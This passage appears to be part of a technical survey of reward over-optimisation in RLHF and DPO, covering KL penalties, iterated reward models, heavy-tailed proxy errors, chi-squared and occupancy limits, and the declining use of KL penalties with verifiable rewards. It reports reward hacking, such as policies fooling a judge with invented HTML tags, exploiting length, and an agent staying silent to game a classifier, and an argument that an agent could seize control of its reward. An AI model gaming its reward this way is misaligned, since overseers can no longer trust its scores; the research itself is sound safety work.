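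A second experiment does compare policies at equal KL, and it contradicts the idea that gold reward depends on KL alone. *Reference resets* replace the reference policy with the current policy at fixed intervals during training. In the idealised calculation, k rounds with weight β lead to the same policy as one round with weight β/k, so a weaker penalty should achieve everything that resets can. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave a higher gold score at a given KL than any fixed β. The win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the tuned penalty. Resets also gave clearly higher win rates for two of the other three models, but made little difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% against 82.5%).

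Over-optimisation therefore depends on the path training takes as well as the KL distance it covers. Ackermann and colleagues found that the policy gradient shrinks after the reward has levelled off, and that the proxy then becomes more accurate on the policy's own outputs. They think long training between resets leads to *flat* regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the proxy reward. Gradient regularisation favours such regions directly by penalising the squared length of the gradient, without limiting KL. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so the support for language models comes from experiments.

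The penalty made the largest difference when the proxy was easy to fool. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but policies learned to confuse it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. By the end of training, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had fallen from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but had risen to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no penalty, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so early stopping would have avoided some of the loss in that run.

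### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods also have a proxy to exploit, because their implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), can be wrong about responses outside the data.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Runs with loose budgets often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

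They compared three losses. Let z be β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred response and the other one.

| Method | Loss | What happens as z grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | the loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | no further push once z reaches 1 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | the loss pulls z back if it passes 1 |

IPO reached lower KL at the same β and over-optimised least. With the largest model, its performance showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its loss, like IPO's, stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a finite size. IPO's loss also narrows the gap if it grows past the target, and perhaps this matters more than having a finite target.

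The RL curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well as the RL curve, so the general rise and fall is better established than the logarithm in the RL formula.

A tight KL budget did not stop the policy from relying on crude features. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its log-ratio, and so its implicit reward. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest pattern in the data. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the over-optimisation. The usual training statistics did not help locate the peak in win rate either. For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate.

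### Retraining the reward model

Developers can use *iterated RLHF* as an alternative to keeping the policy near the reward model's training data. They gather preferences on the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model and run RL again.

Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the distances add up, and a and b stay the same. Adding the gains from all the rounds gives

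R = d (a − b log d + b log k)

Using k rounds instead of one improves the result by b d log k. Each round adds less than the one before, with the second adding 0.69 b d and the fourth 0.29 b d. Retraining does not reduce the loss from random noise, which is part of a.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The main proxy reward models had 70 million parameters. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. When the policy restarted from the original supervised model each round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL by the fourth round. The gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained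 in every design tested.

The choice of data mattered most. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since training on a sample of these preferences the size of one round's data worked less well. Fresh data helps too, because reward models trained only on the newest preferences did much better than the first round's model, with no more data.

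Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst, although it is closer to what the formula assumes. Those policies had already over-optimised and lost much of their variety, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

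All of these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. At 200 nats, this penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the reward, so the collapse in the first round shows the danger of a very weak penalty but is little evidence of how a stronger one would perform.

### How much KL can the data support?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For a KL budget K and M comparisons, they prove in a simple model that the expected gain in gold reward is at most

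σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part that depends on K follows from the Gibbs formula. No policy can beat the best penalised objective, which is β log Z. So for a policy with divergence K from the reference, and for any positive β,

E_π[r] − βK ≤ β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

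If the reference's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the right-hand side is μ + σ²/(2β), and therefore

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

Here β is used only in the proof, and any value gives a valid bound. The tightest bound comes from β = σ/√(2K), which makes the two terms equal and their sum σ√(2K). This ceiling applies to every method, even with a perfect proxy, and best-of-n comes close to it. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ on average, and the ceiling at its KL is 3.44σ.

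The part that depends on M arises because the comparisons cover a limited number of responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The model treats every response's reward as independent, so the comparisons give no information about any other response. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses that were compared, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

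Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget keeps the policy from using all the information in the data, while the extra KL in a larger one can't increase gold reward. If p, the fraction of responses that are relevant, is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ, while a million support 9.9 nats and 4.5σ. Ten times the data justifies only 2.3 more nats and raises the maximum gain by 14%. Nobody can measure p directly, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one.

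The proof uses M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 100,000 comparisons, that covers 447 responses. Since the log of a square root is half the log, some policies achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when M is large enough.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with the proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all n. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the Gibbs policy.

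A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance in this peak (R²) when the labels were noiseless, and 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. But √(log M) is hard to distinguish from plain log M with these data, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over the range of M tested. When rescaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the smallest proxy, R² without noise was 0.992 for √(log M) and 0.990 for log M, and log M fitted slightly better with noise. The tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

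The theory predicts a limit on gold reward but no decline as KL grows, because the proxy in the proof is the average gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected gold reward therefore always equals its expected proxy reward. The warning that a larger KL budget can cause over-optimisation has to come from experiments with real reward models, which are less well calibrated. The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic. Taken literally, it rules out any gain on responses that nobody compared, yet every response in the evaluation was new. Real reward models generalise, and p represents this only loosely.

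The gold rewards are also not exactly normal. Their skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22 across the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. This modest skew probably matters less than heavy tails in the proxy's errors. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, such tails can let the proxy reward rise without any gain in true reward.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies with RL, and their rule does not apply directly to it. With 1,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is at most 7.6 nats, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. Wolf and colleagues had about that much data in their first round, and the severe collapse came only beyond about 200 nats. Much of the KL in RL comes from changes that don't affect the reward, so a limit of log(pM) nats could stop a run long before the policy had used what the reward model learned.

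## When does a KL limit fail to protect the true reward, and what could replace it?

If the proxy rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K) in proxy reward. A small KL limit then leaves little room to exploit errors in the proxy. This bound no longer holds if a few very rare responses have enormous proxy rewards. A KL limit can also fail if the reward model is accurate only on common responses, if an agent drifts into unfamiliar situations through many small changes, or if the reference allows behaviour that the people it imitates would never show.

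### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. Their first theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that average without exceeding the limit.

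The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of all responses with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the probability that a response from the reference policy has a reward above t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

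For example, suppose p = 1/t² and c = 10. Rewards above t then average 2t, so the policy gains about 20.

| Threshold t | Reference's probability | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.00001% | 20 | 0.000002 |

If the tail were exp(−t) instead, the change in the first row would take about 10 nats.

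A KL penalty doesn't help either, whatever the value of β. With a heavy tail, the best value of the penalised objective, β log Z, is infinite, so every policy can be improved on and no Gibbs policy exists.

If V is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policies in the table therefore gain a lot of proxy reward but almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

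The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Other policies also earn very high proxy reward, and Kwa and colleagues think a penalised run is more likely to increase both reward and KL. In the first row, the reference produces a response above the threshold once in 100 million samples, so a typical run would never sample and reinforce one directly. Training might still reach such responses gradually if responses with moderate errors lead to responses with larger ones.

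Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true reward without limit. For normal tails, the Gibbs formula explains this. The optimal policy reweights each response by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) exp(X/β)

Because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. The average true reward is the same as if training had used V itself, and the error's only effect is to increase the KL divergence.

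Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from the paper, V is a standard normal variable. The error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average at every level of V. But a response that scores above 5 is nearly 20,000 times more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky error than an excellent one. As the developer selects more strictly on the proxy, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

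Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. These samples were too small to include events as rare as those in the table, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

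Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall as KL grew, which light-tailed errors can't explain if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors do depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case. If every response's reward is between 0 and 1, K nats of KL can raise the average by at most √(K/2), so 0.0105 nats can add at most about 0.07. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one already meets this condition. The bound has to apply to each response, because if a developer squashes only the average reward into a fixed range, a policy can still get close to the top of that range with almost no KL. Bounding also has a drawback when the true reward is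 heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to care about huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. Bad responses can also still get the top score from a bounded proxy.

### Why KL is a poor measure of uncertainty

Let e(y) be a reward model's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is

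E_π|e| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) |e| ] ≤ ε √( 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref) )

where χ² is again the average of π/π_ref over the policy's outputs, minus 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), builds on a version of this bound for differences in reward between two responses. (They define χ² with an extra factor of ½.)

KL gives no comparable guarantee. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0105 nats but χ² is about 100, so the average error can be ten times ε. In the later rows, KL falls almost to zero while χ² stays at about 100. The same inequality also limits a policy's gain in proxy reward to σ√χ² for any reward with finite variance σ². This limit doesn't apply to the 1/t² tail, which is just heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

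Huang and colleagues study *offline* training, in which the developer has n comparisons between responses from the reference and can't collect more. Their method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. DPO applies a logarithm to each ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). χPO replaces it with

φ(z) = z + log z

and also clips the difference between the two responses' terms to a fixed range.

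The new function comes from an objective that subtracts β(½χ² + KL) from the expected reward. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of the Gibbs policy, gives

r(y) = β φ( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant

The χ² term heavily penalizes large probability ratios. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, so the formula still holds for responses the policy makes very unlikely. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under both terms can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 with both terms and about 485 million with KL alone.

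In the paper's example, the reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n); one is worth 1 and the other 0. All remaining answers are worth 0. About 14% of the time, the dataset contains neither rare answer. The reward model then can't learn from the data which of the two is good, and it may give the worthless one a reward of 1. The table shows what the optimal policies do in this case with n = 1,000.

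| β | KL: safe answer | KL: worthless rare answer | χ² and KL: safe answer | χ² and KL: worthless rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2.4% |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.14, the policy would give the safe answer 94% of the time, so this example doesn't show that every β fails. Huang and colleagues extend the result to every β with a more elaborate construction.

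Their main theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π′. With a suitable β and probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall J(π′) − J(π̂) is at most of order

V exp(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ), where C = 1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref)

Here J is the expected true reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V limits how much the policies' implicit rewards can differ between responses. The number of comparisons needed depends on how well the reference covers π′. For DPO, it depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even if a good policy is well covered. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class contains the optimum of the new objective. The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. With a default β, C replaces √C in the bound.

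The guarantee is weak for rare successes. If the reference is right 1% of the time, the policy that keeps only its correct responses has C = 100. If the reference is right once in a million attempts, C is a million, and the data requirement grows by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can guarantee a good result from coverage of the best policy alone, even if it only has to choose between two possible preference models.

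χPO was tested on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

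The best results of χPO and DPO are within noise of each other, but χPO tolerates a badly chosen β and long training much better. Part of this advantage may come from a tighter limit, since χPO's policies had much lower KL than DPO's at the same β. The result also needs confirmation, because Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, could not reproduce χPO's stability over several passes. They say this leaves open whether χ² makes training properly cautious.

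### Limiting where an agent ends up

An agent that acts over many steps influences which states it reaches. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), compares two ways to limit such an agent. An action-level penalty measures how far the policy's choices diverge from the reference policy's in each state, averaged over states. An occupancy penalty measures the divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions they encounter. In single-turn RLHF, where the whole response counts as one action, the two penalties are the same.

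One of their environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy gives more weight to reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The reference policy rarely produces such glucose levels, so an occupancy penalty detects the change.

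Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation κ (their r) with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference visits. If we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, then

proxy = κ × true + e

where e is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − κ². By the same inequality as before, the policy's average of e is at most √((1 − κ²)χ²). Rearranging gives their main theorem:

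true gain ≥ (1/κ) [ proxy gain − √((1 − κ²) χ²) ]

Here χ² compares the occupancy measures, and the gains are in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. In principle, a developer could use this for early stopping by training only while the right-hand side is rising. This requires knowing κ, so the developer must measure the true reward on some of the reference's behaviour.

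The guarantee covers only mild optimisation. Suppose κ = 0.9, the proxy is normally distributed, and the policy keeps only the reference's highest-scoring outputs. Keeping the top half guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 standard deviations, and keeping the top 10% guarantees at least 0.50. For the top 1%, the lower bound is −1.86, so a gain is no longer guaranteed, although the true gain would be 2.4 if both rewards were jointly normal. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no action-level penalty can guarantee an improvement in general.

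A second network estimates the occupancy divergence by learning to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds in four of the five environments, where higher is better. The occupancy rows compare both states and actions.

| Limit | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
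| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action-level |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action-level |

For glucose control, limiting occupancy instead of actions made a large difference, while using χ² instead of KL made very little. In RLHF, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Occupancy limits weren't always better. In traffic control, a χ² limit on states alone scored −2.18, well below both action-level limits. For each method, the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that weight.

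Occupancy limits don't solve the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that their result applies to KL between occupancy measures too.

### When the reference is only an imitation

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question the use of a pretrained model as the reference for the KL limit. The model learns to predict what people would write by minimising KL(people‖model), so a policy can be close to the model but still act very differently from people. For example, if people never take some action but the model gives it a 0.1% chance, a policy identical to the model has zero KL(policy‖model) but infinite KL(policy‖people).

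Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor known as Solomonoff induction. It is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, and a predictor whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−L). The argument has four steps:

- Take any predictor in the mixture and modify its program so that, after some event E, it switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
- The modification adds Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward and a search for the policy. Simple events and rewards need few bits.
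- If E has never happened, the two versions have made identical predictions, so no amount of data has changed their relative weights. The modified versions still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total.
- The mixture therefore gives the high-reward policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability after E, and the policy's KL divergence from the mixture is at most Δ log 2 nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, an agent could wait for the event and then follow the high-reward policy using about 14 nats of KL divergence, even if the people in the data would never behave that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

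This is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is harmful, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real system can run Solomonoff induction, but argue that a failure of ideal open-minded prediction is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral served as both the reference and the simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. With a constant KL penalty per token, the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good enough strategy. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget for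 the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, after which continued silence was also likely under the reference model. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A low KL per token is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well in a long conversation.

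Silence is a simple behaviour, and the reference model was slow to assign it a low probability, as the theory predicts. But the theorem covers policies that are simple *because* they maximise reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified that part. They infer that people would be less likely than Mixtral to stay silent. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing.

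A χ² limit would penalise the switch in the theorem far more heavily. If the mixture gives the policy a one-in-a-million weight, as with Δ = 20, χ² can be as high as a million. But it would also block a useful policy that was equally rare under the reference. Limiting total variation would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit increases the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people.

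One proposed alternative is to use a *pessimistic imitator* as the reference. It keeps a set of predictors that are plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible predictors give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the predictors disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

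If the set of models includes the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator asks for help less often over time. Nobody can run the exact method on a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

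### Choosing a safeguard

The alternatives guard against different errors, and each leaves others alone.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rewards | rare, enormous errors | bad responses that get the top score |
| χ² penalty | errors on responses the reference rarely gives | errors on common responses |
| Occupancy limit | drift into unfamiliar states | errors in familiar states |
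| Pessimistic imitator | actions that people might never take | bad actions that people do take |
| Ensemble of reward models | errors on which the models disagree | errors they share |
| Caps on reward components | too much of any one component | errors below the caps |

A developer can apply pessimism to the reward instead of the reference policy by training an ensemble of reward models and giving each response the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a multiple of their spread. But if the data make longer answers look better, all the models may learn to overrate length, and then their agreement offers no protection. Cohen and colleagues have a similar concern about approximating their imitator with an ensemble. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

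If the reward adds up several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for politeness, a developer can cap each score at the level where raising it further stops helping. The policy then can't make up for wrong answers with extra politeness. Finding those levels requires measuring the true reward.

An entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised at every bonus weight they tried. At a tenth of that rate it did reasonably well, but the bonus doesn't explain this, because the model won about 50% of comparisons even with a bonus weight of zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat the supervised model it started from, even at a twentieth of the rate that worked with a KL penalty.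 Reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 did not prevent over-optimisation.

Entropy tended to rise in the runs that over-optimised. The entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, which for a language model means random text, so it doesn't keep the policy near responses where the reward model is accurate. Rewarding *low* entropy prevented over-optimisation in the smaller model, but in the larger one it either stalled learning or failed to stop over-optimisation.

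## Is the penalty still useful when the reward can be verified?

A program that compares a final answer with the known solution makes far fewer mistakes than a reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy in the region where the reward is accurate. Many developers have dropped the KL penalty toward a reference model when training on mathematics, programming and tool use. Others keep it for its effects on stability and on abilities that the checker doesn't measure.

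### Arguments on both sides

Developers already trust checkers more than reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, because the model's developers had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale RL. The final RL stage also covered general requests, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, since longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert likewise links the penalty's shrinking role to the lower risk of over-optimisation with verifiable rewards.

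Another argument for dropping the penalty is that learning long reasoning usually moves a model far from its starting point. In principle, the model could stay close. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that produces only the reference's correct solutions is 4.6 nats away, however long those solutions are. But gradient training rarely finds that policy. It also changes wording and style at many tokens that have little to do with correctness, and those changes add up. A drift of 0.02 nats per token comes to 200 nats over a 10,000-token response. At β = 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives as an example of a common value, the penalty would be 8, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, it would be 0.2. The same β is therefore much stricter for long responses than for short ones.

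The penalty also takes memory and compute. A 32-billion-parameter reference model stored at two bytes per parameter occupies 64 GB, and it must process every sampled response. The overhead is smaller for developers who train a low-rank adapter, because they can recover the reference model by switching the adapter off.

The best argument for keeping the penalty is stability. Shah and colleagues, for example, found that their asynchronous training runs were unstable without one. Checkers are also imperfect, since a faulty program can pass weak tests.

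The argument that the penalty preserves a model's abilities is weaker when the penalty is as small as those now in use. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. The model's reasoning was still hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance but made the text more readable.

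### What developers do

The table lists several recipes for reasoning models and agents. *DeepTool* (2026) trains models to use tools while they reason. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The entries for GLM-5 and Kimi come from Lambert's lecture.

| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference | Limit on updates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage | β = 0.001, k3 in the loss, reference replaced every 400 steps | clipping with ε = 10 |
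| DeepTool | β = 0 | clipping |
| TMax | β = 0 | drops tokens by total variation |
| GLM-5 | none | drops tokens that have drifted |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | none, and no reference model | drops tokens outside a log-ratio range |

DeepSeek-R1's clipping was also very loose. With ε = 10, the importance ratio can rise to 11 before it is clipped, and the lower limit of −9 never applies because the ratio is always positive. The developers report that a low ε cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high ε could make training unstable.

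DAPO has no penalty either, and Mittal and colleagues cite Magistral and MiniMax-M1 among the works that report better performance without one. Practice has moved away from the penalty, but Mittal and colleagues also list Kimi k1.5 and Composer 2, a 2026 model from the coding company Cursor, among the large-scale recipes that use an ordinary KL penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 also kept a penalty, with a corrected gradient.

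A recipe's success isn't evidence that other settings would do worse. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", which explains their choice but doesn't show that removing it helped. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but clipping, like any trust region, only slows that deviation.

The choice for TMax was based on a comparison, in which a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, and they found other ways to stabilise training. They kept the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, and they drew more responses per prompt. They also improved the software that runs each task in isolation. In some cases, reducing noise from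 that software allowed training to continue smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

Lambert adds that instability in TMax increased in tasks with more than 10 assistant turns and was absent in those with fewer than 5. He argues that in long tasks, the policy's drift from the sampler causes failures before its drift from the starting model does. If so, a penalty toward the starting model addresses the problem only indirectly and also limits how much the policy can learn.

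### Comparing different values of β

Mittal and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems, each with no penalty and with two values of β. They sampled fresh responses for every update, so training used almost no old data. They trained the two 3-billion-parameter models for 500 steps with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with up to 4,096. The table gives average accuracy at the last checkpoint, over two benchmarks for the smaller models and three recent competitions for the larger one.

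| Model | Untrained | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.5 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.2 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 26.1 |

The larger penalty reduced accuracy for every model and about halved Qwen3-4B's gain. Mittal and colleagues conclude more generally that relying more on the task reward improves performance. Their results don't support removing the penalty altogether. For the smaller models, β = 0.0001 and β = 0 gave nearly equal results. Qwen3-4B did better with β = 0.0001 than with no penalty on the 2024 AIME (45.3% against 40.9%) and the 2025 AIME (35.8% against 32.2%), but slightly worse on the third competition. The advantage may be noise, because each AIME has only 30 problems and the tables don't show variation between training runs.

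Setting β = 0.01 probably lowered accuracy because the KL builds up over a response. At that weight, a drift of 0.05 nats per token over 2,000 tokens would lower the objective by one point, as much as a correct answer adds. The optimiser then has to limit changes throughout the response, including those that might help on new problems. The Gibbs formula does not explain the drop, because its ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(100) and would almost always solve any problem that the reference solves even once in a billion attempts.

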